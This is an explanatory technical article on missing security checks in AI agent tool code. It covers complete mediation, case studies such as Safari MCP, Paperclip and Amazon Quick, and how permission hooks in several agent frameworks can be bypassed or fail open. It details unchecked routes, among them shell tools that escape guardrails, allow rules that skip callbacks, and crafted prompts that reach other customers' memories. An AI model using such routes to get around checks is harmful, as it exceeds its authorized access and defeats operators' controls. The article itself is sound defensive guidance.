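# Missing security checks in AI agent code: how tools bypass them and how to prevent, test for and detect the gaps

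## What is an in-code security check, and what must it guarantee?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records, write code and move money. One common way to limit these actions is an in-code security check, which is a test inside the application that allows or denies an action just before the application performs it. For instance, a refund check might refuse any amount above a limit. The check protects only the code that calls it. If a programmer writes a second refund function and leaves out the call, that function can issue refunds of any size, and the program runs without an error.

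### From a tool call to its effect

A language model only produces text, so developers let it act by giving it tools. These are functions in the application, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run that function with particular arguments. The call has no effect outside the model until the harness, the program around the model, reads it and runs the named function. The function may do other work, such as looking up an order or converting a currency, before it reaches the one step that has the effect, such as the request that makes a payment provider send money. That step is the protected operation. The application can stop the action at any point before it, but once the money has been sent, the shop can only ask for it back.

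Take a support agent for an online shop, an invented example but an ordinary one. Its developers give it a tool called `issue_refund`. Before the tool contacts the payment provider, a check applies two rules: the refund may not exceed 100 dollars, and it must go to the customer who placed the order. Some months later the support team wants to compensate everyone whose parcel arrived late, and another developer writes `bulk_refund`, which takes a list of refunds and calls the payment client (the library that talks to the provider) directly. In outline:

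```
def issue_refund(user, order, amount, recipient):
    if not refund_allowed(user, order, amount, recipient):
        return "denied"
    payments.refund(recipient, amount)

def bulk_refund(user, refunds):
    for r in refunds:
        payments.refund(r.recipient, r.amount)
```

Both functions work, but the second pays any amount to any recipient that the model puts in the list. A test that sends three small refunds to three real customers passes. Every test of `issue_refund` also passes, because nobody changed that function.

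### Deciding, enforcing and exposing

The check in `issue_refund` has two parts. The function `refund_allowed` decides whether this user may refund this amount, on this order, to this recipient, and the `if` statement acts on that decision. Security engineers use the term "policy decision point" for the component that returns allow or deny, and "policy enforcement point" for the place that requests the decision and stops the action on a denial. Here they are on the same line, but in a larger system the decision may come from a separate service.

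The split explains what went wrong with `bulk_refund`. The decision function still exists and its rules are still correct, but the new tool never calls it. Lowering the limit from 100 dollars to 50 would therefore have no effect on `bulk_refund`.

Enforcement must also happen before the tool runs. *AI Agent Security Architecture*, a guide from Arcjet, which sells in-code checks, applies this to supervisors, second models that watch the first one's actions. If a supervisor returns a denial after the tool has run, the guide counts that as observability, not prevention. The same seems true of any decision point, whether or not it contains a model.

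Choosing which tools an agent can use does not authorize the individual calls it makes, though developers sometimes treat the tool list as the control. If the harness removes `issue_refund` from the tools it shows the model, the agent can't request refunds. If the tool stays, each call still needs a check on whether that particular refund, such as 80 dollars to a given card, may go ahead. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry on missing authorization in a public catalog of software weaknesses, illustrates the gap with a message board program. The program verifies the user's password, then displays any private message the user requests by number without confirming that it is addressed to that user. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) applies the same view to agents and treats every tool call as a separate access decision.

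Many developers write the limit into the prompt, with a sentence such as "never refund more than 100 dollars". This helps but does not enforce the limit. A model that has read the rule will usually follow it and can explain it to the customer. Unlike the check, the rule also applies to every tool at once, including tools written later. But the model also reads customers' emails, web pages and tool results as text, and these sometimes contain instructions planted by an attacker. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this with older software flaws caused by keeping code and data in the same memory, and notes that no security measure then available for language models offered a formal guarantee. Models have improved a good deal since, but the argument doesn't depend on how often they err. If a model disregards its prompt, the payment client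 still receives a valid request and pays, whereas the payment line never runs if `refund_allowed` returns false. For that reason, Chinaei's own enforcement layer makes its decisions from explicit rules instead of leaving them to the model it is checking.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

`bulk_refund` violates a requirement that is about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In the shop, that would include the nightly job that retries failed refunds and the script an engineer runs by hand after an outage. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source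 of each request. Because permissions change, Saltzer and Schroeder advise caution about any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues apply this principle to agents and require the check to run on each attempt, so approval for one refund in a conversation does not authorize the next.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explain that an unwanted access path can go unnoticed for years because people don't try improper paths in normal use. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to start from no access and grant permission explicitly, makes mistakes easier to notice, since a mistake tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains. If a mechanism instead starts from access and lists exclusions, a mistake tends to let people in without anyone noticing.

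An in-code check falls on the wrong side of this division, however strict its rules are. `refund_allowed` may deny by default and permit refunds only under listed conditions, but the payment client underneath carries out any well-formed refund from code that holds the shop's credentials. The check can only block some of those refunds, so code that omits it can issue any of them.

Three years before Saltzer and Schroeder, the US Air Force's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of those the user or program is authorized to make. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

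All three requirements matter for agents. A coding agent with write access to the repository that holds its own checks could tamper with them, and a policy with two thousand rules is hard to verify. Missing checks violate the requirement that the system always invoke the mechanism, and meeting the other two requirements does not prevent this. Even if `refund_allowed` were correct and the agent could not modify it, `bulk_refund` would still pay refunds without calling it.

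Anderson concludes that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and fully analyzable. His example is a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system did input and output on the user's behalf, and most of it ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. By the same reasoning, the new `bulk_refund` tool is now part of the shop's security apparatus. Its safety depends on its own few lines of code and on the model, which supplies the list of refunds.

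### The path condition

For an agent, complete mediation comes down to a condition on routes. A route is any path through the code by which execution can reach a protected operation, and an entry point is any place where execution can start, such as a chat message, a queue message, a scheduled job or an administrator's script. The condition reads:

> Whenever a route from any entry point *e* to any protected operation *p* performs *p* for actor *a* with arguments *x*, an allow decision for that same *a*, *p* and *x* comes earlier on that route.

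A single unchecked route breaks the condition, however many other routes are checked. A team with checks on 39 of its 40 tools has 97.5% coverage by tool, but the remaining tool may still issue refunds of any size. Counting tools can also miss unchecked routes, because one tool can reach the payment client through two branches, one for ordinary customers and one for wholesale accounts, with the check on only one of them.

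The word "same" excludes some cases in which a check did run:

- The check tested the permissions of the agent's service account, while the refund was for a customer with narrower rights.
- The check allowed the agent to read the order, and the code went on to refund it.
- The check approved 90 dollars, a later line added the shipping cost, and the provider received a request for 110.

The last case is a good reason to put the check immediately before the protected operation, where little code remains that could alter the arguments. `issue_refund` passes the same values to the check and to the provider. The condition also requires the check to return an allow. If the check times out and the application proceeds anyway, that run violates the condition even though the source code calls the check. Engineers call this failing open, and they call refusing the operation failing closed.

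### Missing checks and wrong checks

MITRE's catalog distinguishes two failures that people often confuse. In CWE-862, missing authorization, the product doesn't check whether an attempted action is authorized, while in CWE-863, incorrect authorization, it checks but does so wrongly. `bulk_refund` is a clear case of missing authorization. If `refund_allowed` compared an amount in dollars with a limit in cents, that would be incorrect authorization. Fixing `bulk_refund` by running the existing check on each item would arguably be incorrect authorization too, because five hundred refunds of 90 dollars would all pass and no rule checks the total.

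MITRE's *CWE-638*, a narrower entry under missing authorization, covers failure to use complete mediation. One of its examples, from web programming, resembles the refund case. The developer checks access in the pages that users see but not in the library file behind them, which a visitor can request directly.

Missing and wrong checks sometimes overlap. MITRE lists a gateway whose authorization settings default to "allow" as an observed example of both weaknesses. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a defender can read and test a wrong check and may have a log of its decisions. When the check is missing, there is no code to review and no decision to log, so the defender has to start from the protected operation and work out what leads to it.

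Missing checks are also common, at least in software generally. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth the year before. The ranking draws on about 40,000 vulnerability records and scores each weakness by frequency and severity. According to @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026), a Japanese trade press report, missing authorization scored 13.28 and incorrect authorization, in 17th place, scored 4.14. MITRE changed its counting method that year, which may explain part of the rise. It also counted no missing authorization entries in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. None of these figures are specific to AI agents. MITRE does label missing authorization as often prevalent in AI and machine learning, a label it doesn't give incorrect authorization, but it publishes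 no count to support this.

### Why teams still put the check in the code

A developer can easily leave the check out, and some teams move it elsewhere, for example into a gateway that all tool traffic passes through or a sandbox around the agent. The argument for keeping it in the application is that only the application has all the facts a good decision needs. To judge one refund, the shop's check needs the signed-in user, the tenant (which of several client companies the account belongs to), the order and its owner, and the state of the workflow, including whether a manager has already approved this refund. A component on the network receives only an outgoing payment request with an amount and a card reference.

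Arcjet makes this argument at length and adds two practical points. First, by the time a request reaches the network, the application may already have changed its own records or put messages on a queue, and blocking the request doesn't undo that. Second, a check in the code can return a specific answer, such as "approval required", so the agent can ask a person for approval. A network block often reaches the application as a generic connection error, and the application may then retry the action without being sure what happened the first time.

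Arcjet has a commercial interest in in-code security, but MITRE, which sells no such product, also advises developers to tie access checks to business logic. MITRE notes that these checks may differ from those on generic resources such as files and database records. For example, a database may restrict medical records to one database user, while each record should be open only to the patient and the patient's doctor. Arcjet itself names missed integrations as a main blind spot of in-code security and warns that a new tool or an alternate code path can omit the check. To address this, it recommends shared wrappers around consequential operations, centrally governed policy, code review, tests that prove a denied action never executes, and telemetry that identifies unprotected tools. It gives no figures for how well any of these measures works.

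## How does a new tool or a second route end up without the check?

Usually the check is still in the code, but a developer put it on the path that the existing tools take, and later code reaches the same operation another way. Safari MCP, an open-source project, is an unusually well-documented case because its maintainer published an account of three audits of one check. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools on separate servers. Safari MCP lets a coding agent operate the user's own Safari browser, which is already logged in to the user's email and bank. The maintainer set one rule, which was that the agent may act only on tabs it opened itself.

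### Safari MCP: one check, three audits

In *My safety guard protected 2 tools and trusted the other 20*, the maintainer, כהן (Cohen), describes writing the ownership check early and putting it in a wrapper, a function that the tools `safari_click` and `safari_fill` both called to reach the browser. Cohen saw both tools refuse to act on a tab the agent didn't own, and moved on.

About twenty other tools that change a page never called that wrapper. They set cookies, wrote to the page's storage, uploaded files, chose menu options and answered dialogs by calling the browser engine directly. Judging by its name, `extensionOrFallback`, the wrapper's main job was to choose between a browser extension and a fallback method. Tools that didn't need that choice probably had no reason to call it, so they ran without the ownership check.

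Cohen moved the check into a separate function, `_assertTabOwnership()`, and called it first in each of these tools. That closed the known gaps, but whoever writes the next tool still has to remember the call. Cohen concludes that a check must either sit at a point that every path provably passes through or appear on every path. Whether a wrapper can be such a point depends on its design.

The second audit concerned `safari_run_script`, which runs a batch of steps such as navigating, clicking and filling in a form. The tool checked ownership only once, before the first step. If a later step switched tabs or navigated, the batch could end up in one of the user's tabs, and the next click would land there. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem, because the thing the code checked changes before the code acts on it. Calls that a framework resumes after a pause, or replays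 from a saved run, can have the same problem. The batch tool also exempted steps that ran JavaScript, although the standalone JavaScript tool had no such exemption.

The repaired tool checks ownership at every step. A navigation step registers its destination the same way the standalone tool does. A refused step ends the whole batch, which seems right because the model planned the remaining steps on the assumption that the earlier ones would succeed.

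By the third audit every tool called the check, but the check could still fail because the record of owned tabs was unreliable. The browser extension kept that record in the memory of a background worker, which the browser can stop and restart at any time, and each restart emptied the record. The code took an empty record to mean that the agent had not yet opened a tab, and for compatibility it allowed actions in that state. A routine restart therefore switched the check off until the agent next opened a tab. A reviewer could not have found this fault by reading the tools alone, since every tool contained the call. Cohen's repair keeps the record in storage that survives a restart.

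The same audit found two faulty checks. The first compared web addresses by their opening characters, so an agent that owned a page under `/org` also appeared to own `/org-evil` on the same site. The second was a 30-minute expiry that never took effect in a long session, because every save of the record reset its timestamps. Cohen now requires the match to end at a slash, preserves the original timestamps, and keeps the matching rules in a separate module with its own tests. According to Cohen, all the repairs shipped in version 2.13.0.

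The project's later documentation describes a stricter design, in which Safari MCP can run as one shared server for several agents and each session puts a unique marker in the page it opens. If the server can't find the marked tab again, every tool stops instead of using the frontmost tab, which is usually the user's. According to the documentation, some setups route several agents through a single client, and the server then treats them as one session. The check still runs in those setups, but it can't tell the agents apart.

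The rule protects against ordinary accidents as well as attackers. *An AI agent overwrote two of my browser tabs*, by כהן (Cohen), describes another incident in the same project, in which a tab-tracking bug let the agent navigate away from two of the maintainer's own pages, both with unsaved work.

### Equivalent operations: Paperclip

The unprotected Safari tools resembled the protected ones, but a missing check is harder to notice when the second route has a different name and purpose. Paperclip is an open-source platform for managing groups of agents, which it calls companies. An operator can create a company directly or import one from a bundle of files that defines its agents and the commands they run. Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, reports that creating a company directly required the rights of an instance administrator, who controls the whole installation, while importing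 a new one required only board-level access, a lower rank.

An import also creates a company, and it adds agents whose configured commands the server will run with its own privileges. So Paperclip applied the weaker check to the arguably more powerful operation. Board-level access was also easy to get, because by default anyone could register without confirming an email address, and new users could approve their own credentials. Together, these faults let a stranger run commands on the server. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-41679, received the maximum severity score of 10.

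The import route tested for board access, but nothing on it tested for the right to create a company. MITRE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026), the official vulnerability record, lists missing authorization among the causes, along with improper authentication and an insecure default. "Missing authorization" fits the path condition, which requires an allow decision for the same operation, though one could also call this a wrong check because the route did run a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports that the fix was to require instance administrator rights for new-company imports from version 2026.416.0 onward.

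Most applications have pairs like this. Copying, restoring from a backup, merging and bulk editing can all create or change records that another function protects. In the online shop, cancelling an order might refund it automatically, and a developer who searches the code for "refund tools" could easily overlook the cancellation.

Layani also found Paperclip routes with no access check, which exposed agent documentation, information about the deployment's health and some activity data. The checks were missing because authorization was opt-in for each route, so whoever wrote a route had to add the check. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this open-by-default arrangement.

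### Enforcement only in the interface: Amazon Quick

Some restrictions are enforced only in the user interface. Amazon Quick, a business intelligence service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes AI chat agents that administrators can switch off through a feature called custom permissions. Jason Kao of Fog Security denied all chat agent capabilities for an entire account, signed in as an ordinary user and called the service's programming interface (API) directly, and the agent still answered. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) reports that AWS had enforced the restriction in the user interface but had no matching check on the server. Fog Security's own report, *QuickSight Authorization Bypass*, says that AWS hid the front-end components.

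A developer who tests such a restriction by clicking through the product will miss the gap, because the chat button is gone and an ordinary user has no other obvious way in. Scripts and agents could still call the API directly. Administrators had no second control, because AWS's general access policies don't govern features inside Quick, so an explicit denial there had no effect on the chat agents. AWS also sets up a default chat agent as soon as a customer activates the service, so there was always an agent to reach.

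Fog Security reported the gap on March 4, 2026. AWS began deploying a fix on March 11 and finished the next day. The server now rejects the same call. AWS rated the severity as "none", published no advisory and did not notify customers. Fog Security's Kao objected that administrators had relied on a control that did not work and that AWS should have told its customers. On May 13, AWS told Help Net Security that no customer data had been at risk and that customers didn't need to do anything.

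AWS's rating makes sense if severity means exposure of data to outsiders, since Fog Security observed no access across accounts. But the rating fits poorly with the control's purpose, which was to keep the feature off. If a company had assured an auditor that its staff could not use AI chat agents, it would have been wrong and would have had no way of knowing.

Until August, every new AI capability in Quick was open to all users on release, and administrators had to react afterward. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026) introduces a setting that denies new capabilities until an administrator allows them. This addresses the new-tool problem directly, but only for permission profiles where an administrator turns it on. Every new capability also needs the March repair, or something like it, because the setting has no effect if the server doesn't check it.

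### Legacy functions: zeph-tools

Developers often keep an older function for compatibility after writing its replacement, and a check added to the replacement doesn't run when code calls the older function. The Rust library zeph-tools shows how this happens and how to fix it.

The Zeph library has a component that wraps the code for running tools and applies policy rules first. Four functions can run a tool through it. The two current functions, one for ordinary calls and one for calls a user has already confirmed, take a structured call that names the tool. Their two older equivalents take the model's response as plain text and don't supply the tool name that the rules need to match against. According to comments in Zeph's *policy_gate.rs* (2026), these legacy calls bypass policy and remain only for backward compatibility.

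Despite those comments, both legacy functions return an error without running anything, on the reasoning that the component exists only when policy is switched on. A test confirms that they refuse. The comment about bypassing is therefore out of date, or at least misleading, and this version has no gap at that point. Refusing was the right choice because a call that the policy cannot evaluate should not go through by default.

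Zeph's developer also applied the same rules in the function for confirmed calls, again with a test, although a developer might reasonably assume that a user's confirmation makes a policy check unnecessary. Someone who wraps an interface like this has to decide whether each function that can run a tool needs the check, including functions that nobody calls any more. The stale comment here described a gap that no longer existed, but a comment can also describe a check that has since been removed.

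### New parameters: the Strands tools

A route can lose its protection even when the tool, the check and the call between them all stay in place, if the tool accepts an argument that the check doesn't examine. In the summer of 2026, AWS published two bulletins on the ready-made tools in Strands Agents, its open-source kit for building agents.

AWS's July 31 bulletin, *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), concerns a tool that makes web requests. An operator could attach a credential to the tool and list the hosts allowed to receive that credential. The check compared the requested address with the list, but the tool also let the model choose a proxy, an intermediate server that the request passes through. A request to an approved host passed the check, and the credential went to the proxy first. AWS fixed this in version 0.8.2 and advised operators to replace credentials they had configured this way. It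 also advised them to set any proxy through environment variables until they upgraded, so that the model could not choose it.

AWS's August 6 bulletin, *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), covers three tools that store an agent's memories. The tools separated customers' memories only by the namespace field, which the model could set. A crafted prompt could therefore lead the agent to read, change or delete another customer's memories. AWS fixed this in version 0.8.3. Its interim advice was to use the tools only where every request belongs to one fixed namespace.

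AWS classes the web request flaw as incorrect authorization, which seems right, since the code checked the address but not where the data would go. The memory tools are closer to a missing check. The namespace was the boundary, but nothing compared it with the customer making the request. In both cases, the restriction depended on a value that the application should have supplied from what it knew about the operator or the signed-in user.

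AWS doesn't say whether its developers added the restrictions or the parameters first, but adding a parameter later can leave a gap in an existing check. An optional argument looks like a minor edit, and existing tests still pass because none of them uses it. For example, the shop's `issue_refund` might gain a `currency` argument. If the check still compares only the number with 100, a refund of 100 British pounds passes, even though the shop meant the limit in dollars.

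### Why the risk grows with the number of call sites

All of these gaps depend on someone remembering something at a particular place in the code. The more such places there are, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose an application has *n* call sites that each need the check, and each lacks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them have the check with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one gap is:

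> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 40 call sites has an independent 2% chance of omitting the check, the probability that at least one omits it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

| Call sites | 0.5% chance of omission at each | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

*Chance of at least one missing check, if omissions are independent.*

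Only a very low error rate can offset this growth. To bring the chance of any gap at 40 sites down to 5%, the team would have to omit the check at only about 0.13% of sites, or roughly one in 780. Safari MCP now lists 97 tools. Not all of them change a page, but the project is well past the size at which care alone is likely to prevent gaps.

The 2% rate is only an illustration, and omissions in real code are often not independent. In Safari MCP, about twenty of some twenty-two tools lacked the check, which would almost never happen if each tool independently had a 2% chance of omitting it. Those tools all lacked the check because it was in a function they didn't use. Copying has a similar effect, since a developer or coding assistant that uses an existing tool as a template will copy its omission too.

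Even if omissions aren't independent, a 2% rate per site puts the chance of at least one gap among the 40 sites between 2% and 80%. The chance is 2% if all the sites are always right or wrong together, and 80% (40 × 2%) if no two ever fail at the same time. The expected number of unchecked sites is 0.8 however the omissions cluster, so clustering makes a gap less likely but much larger when it occurs. Clustered gaps are probably also easier to find, since an auditor who tests any one of twenty unprotected tools will discover the pattern.

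### How common are missing checks in practice?

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 open-source MCP servers and verified 253 bugs in 118 of them, or 43%. None of the bugs is a case of missing authorization, but that is a result of the study's method, so the study doesn't show how common missing authorization is.

ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on many generated inputs and watches for failures. It uses each tool's description to infer what an argument means, for example that a string is a path to a file inside a workspace. It then supplies values that break the implied rule and records whether the tool accepts them. Ananto and colleagues built 74 such tests, and none of them checks whether the caller had permission to perform the action. A tool that refunds any order for any user would pass if it rejected the invalid values.

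Three classes make up 237 of the 253 bugs. In 115 the tool returned dangerous input unaltered in its output, in 64 it opened files outside the permitted folder, and in 58 it let input forge log entries. The file bugs come closest to the subject of this section, because the tool lacked a test just before a sensitive operation. But that test would check the form of an argument, so it would not establish whether a given user may read a given file.

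The sample is biased in the same direction. Ananto and colleagues started from 13,875 catalog records and kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. They then kept only the servers on which at least one tool call succeeded without outside credentials, which excluded most servers that needed an account or a backend. A Google Workspace server stayed in the sample, but only one of its tools worked because the test environment had no Google account. Tools that send email, move money or edit customer records usually need such an account, so the study provides the least evidence about the tools where a missing permission check would do the most harm. It also tested calls one at a time, which would not reveal a batch of calls that switches to the wrong tab partway through.

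Other counts of MCP flaws have different limitations. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, audited 414 servers reachable from the internet and found at least one authentication weakness in 380 of them, or 92%. Authentication establishes who is calling, so a server without it can hardly check each caller's permissions. But a server with perfect authentication may still have tools that don't check permissions. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 24 validated flaws in MCP software, drawn from public vulnerability records. Most are command injection, path traversal and remote code execution. Such records include only flaws that someone found and chose to publish. The Amazon Quick gap led to no advisory, and gaps in a company's private agents rarely lead to one.

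For software in general, the usual source is OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks the most serious risks to web applications. Its 2025 list puts broken access control first, as the 2021 list did. OWASP states that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in this category. It also states, as Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* points out, that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control, which contradicts the 3.73% figure if both are read literally.

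The lower figure is most likely an average over the separate weaknesses. OWASP's score table, which the blog post *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026) reproduces, gives an average incidence of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15%. If 40 weaknesses each affect 3.74% of applications on average, the average application has about 1.5 of them, so every application could have at least one. If the weaknesses occurred independently, the share with at least one would be 78%, by the formula for call sites. So 3.73% probably greatly understates the share of applications with an access control problem.

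Neither OWASP figure measures how often checks are missing. The category also includes exposure of sensitive information and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chooses. Average coverage was 42.93%, which suggests that testers looked for a typical weakness in fewer than half of the applications. The data also cover web applications in general and don't separate out agents. Estimating how often an agent's tools lack their checks would require listing the protected operations in a sample of real agents and tracing every route to each one, which none of these studies did.

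## Which tool calls escape the checks built into agent frameworks?

Many teams get the loop that reads a tool call and runs the tool from an agent framework, a library that supplies the harness. They put their check in one of the framework's hooks, which are points where it runs the developer's own code. Because the framework runs the tools that the model requests, a developer who adds a tool might not have to remember to add a check, but only if the hook covers that kind of tool call. Each hook misses some kinds, and a few of these are easy to run into.

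Even a hook that applies to every tool call runs only inside the framework. If the online shop's nightly job retries failed refunds by calling the payment client directly, no hook runs because no model has made a tool call.

### Tools that take another path through the framework

The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) calls its checks guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes three kinds. Input guardrails examine the user's first message, output guardrails examine the final answer, and tool guardrails run before and after a single tool call. Only a tool guardrail runs at the right point to check a tool call that issues a refund.

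By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent to save time. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers, so a guardrail that detects a fraudulent refund request might stop the run only after the refund has gone out. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. Input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a workflow, so if a front-desk agent passes the customer to a refunds agent, the refunds agent's own input guardrails don't run.

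Tool guardrails can allow a call, reject it with a message or stop the whole run. They apply to function tools, which developers write with the SDK's `tool()` function. They don't apply to hosted tools, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, a more detailed Japanese edition of the guide, adds two exceptions. A handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, looks like a tool to the model but takes a separate path through the SDK. And `agent.asTool()`, which turns an agent into a tool, doesn't directly offer the guardrail options. Arcjet, which reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026, reports that developers can now configure tool guardrails for tools from local MCP servers. Hosted MCP tools still can't have them.

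The uncovered tools include shell tools, whose commands can do anything their credentials permit, which may include contacting the payment provider. If a team puts a guardrail on `issue_refund` but also gives the agent a shell tool, the agent may still be able to issue a refund through the shell.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends approvals for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. An approval pauses the run until a person or a policy accepts the call, even after a handoff or inside a nested agent. But a developer has to request approval for each tool, just as each function tool needs its own guardrail, so `bulk_refund` has neither by default. OpenAI also advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect, rather than rely only on agent-level guardrails.

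### Approvals that come before the check

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has a callback named `canUseTool`, a function that receives a proposed call and returns a decision. A developer could easily assume that it receives every call. In fact it comes last in the evaluation order that Anthropic documents:

1. **Hooks.** The developer's `PreToolUse` hooks run first. A hook can deny the call or pass it on, and a hook that allows the call doesn't skip steps 2 and 3.
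2. **Deny rules.** A matching rule denies the call in every permission mode.
3. **Ask rules.** A matching rule normally sends the call straight to `canUseTool`, even if a later step would have approved it.
4. **Permission mode.** The `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly every call that gets this far. The `acceptEdits` mode approves file edits and some file commands inside the working directory. In the default mode the call moves on.
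5. **Allow rules.** A rule in `allowed_tools` or in a settings file approves the calls it matches. Some calls need no rule, such as reading a file in the working directory.
6. **The `canUseTool` callback.** It decides the calls that no earlier step settled.

An approval in step 4 or 5 ends the evaluation, so the callback never runs. Suppose the shop's developers call `refund_allowed` from `canUseTool`, then list `issue_refund` in `allowed_tools` because the agent needs it. Listing a tool approves it in advance, so no refund reaches the check until the developers take `issue_refund` off the list. The list also doesn't restrict Claude to the tools on it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude can still run shell commands and write files even if the developers list only the file-reading tool.

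The TypeScript version of the SDK emits a warning with the code `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED` when a query starts with a callback that the settings will probably bypass. The warning appears for `bypassPermissions` mode and for `allowedTools` entries that contain only a tool's name. It doesn't block anything, and it doesn't cover `acceptEdits` mode, narrower entries such as `Bash(ls *)`, or allow rules from settings files. The settings files are probably the most troublesome of these, because someone can add a rule there without changing the agent's code.

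Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a `PreToolUse` hook. The hook runs in step 1, so it can block calls that later steps would approve, even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

A hook can still miss calls if the developer limits it to certain tools. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes an example hook to stop Claude from changing `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys. A matcher restricts the hook to the Write and Edit tools, so it doesn't run if Claude writes the same file with a shell command. This is the same problem of equivalent operations as with Paperclip's import function. Without the matcher, the hook runs for every tool, but its code then has to recognize a file write in a shell command, which is much harder than reading a file path from a named argument.

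Deny rules have a similar limit. A rule against editing a folder also blocks common shell commands that write there, but a script that opens the file directly can get through. Anthropic refers developers to the operating system's sandbox for that case. A deny rule also fails if it uses the wrong tool name. Path rules for all the file-writing tools go under the name `Edit`, so a rule written as `Write(path)` matches no call.

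### Tools and agents that nobody listed

LangChain, another widely used framework, offers middleware that pauses tool calls for human review. The developer lists the tools to pause in a setting called `interruptOn`. Any tool not listed runs without a pause, so a new tool is unprotected until someone adds it to the list.

The developer can also narrow the review with a `when` condition, such as one that pauses only large refunds. The middleware evaluates this condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition is false by then, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop requires review only outside office hours. The agent proposes a refund at midnight, a manager rejects it at nine the next morning, and the refund goes out because the office is now open. LangChain tells developers that the condition must give the same result for the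 same call, but the middleware raises an error about a changed result only in one of its two modes, and only if the result changed for some of the paused calls and not others. A condition that depends only on the call's arguments avoids the problem.

LangChain's `wrapToolCall` hook is a better place for a check on all tools. According to LangChain, the hook runs around each tool call and gives the middleware a handler that executes the tool. The middleware may call this handler once, several times or not at all. The first middleware in the list wraps all the others. The path condition therefore favors putting a security check last, closest to the tool, because any middleware listed after the check can change the arguments it approved or retry the call without a second decision. LangChain's advice to place critical middleware first seems wrong, or at least incomplete, for security checks.

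Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has both a local and a global hook. *Types of Callbacks* describes the local one, `before_tool_callback`, which a developer sets on an individual agent. It covers the tools that this agent's model requests, including other agents used as tools. If a colleague gives `issue_refund` to a second agent and forgets the callback, that agent issues refunds unchecked. *Plugins* describes the global hook. A developer registers a plugin once, and it applies to every agent and tool under the same runner, the component that executes the agents. Google recommends plugins over callbacks for security policies, and a good reason to follow that advice is that a plugin also covers agents added later under the same runner.

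Plugin order can also cause a policy check to be skipped. In Python, ADK runs plugins in the listed order and stops at the first one that returns a value, skipping the remaining plugins and the agent's own callbacks. If a plugin that caches tool results comes before the policy plugin, the agent can receive a cached result without a policy check. This is harmless for a refund, because no money moves, but a tool that looks up customer records could show one customer's data to another if the cache doesn't keep them separate.

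### When the check itself crashes

The frameworks also differ in what they do when a check doesn't return a decision. In the Claude Agent SDK, a `PreToolUse` callback that times out blocks the tool call, but one that crashes or returns nothing lets the call continue to the later permission steps. In `bypassPermissions` mode, those steps approve almost any call. Recent versions have an option, `onFailure: "block"`, that blocks the call when the callback crashes, but only if the error reaches the SDK. If the callback catches its own error and returns an empty result, the SDK treats that as no decision and lets the call continue.

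Google's ADK is stricter with a single callback. The tool runs only if the callback returns None, Python's value for "nothing", so returning an empty dictionary by mistake blocks the call. With a list of callbacks, ADK goes on to the next callback after an empty dictionary, and if that one returns None, the tool runs. To deny a call, a callback should therefore return a non-empty dictionary, such as one containing the reason.

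LangChain advises developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent. That is sensible for middleware that counts tokens, but a security check that catches an error and then calls the handler fails open, so the tool runs unchecked. On an error, the check needs to return a denial as the tool's result. Arcjet points out that in OpenAI's SDK, whether a guardrail fails open or closed depends on how the developer wrote it. OpenAI advises that cybersecurity agents fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

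| Hook | Calls it covers | Calls it misses | If the check gives no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
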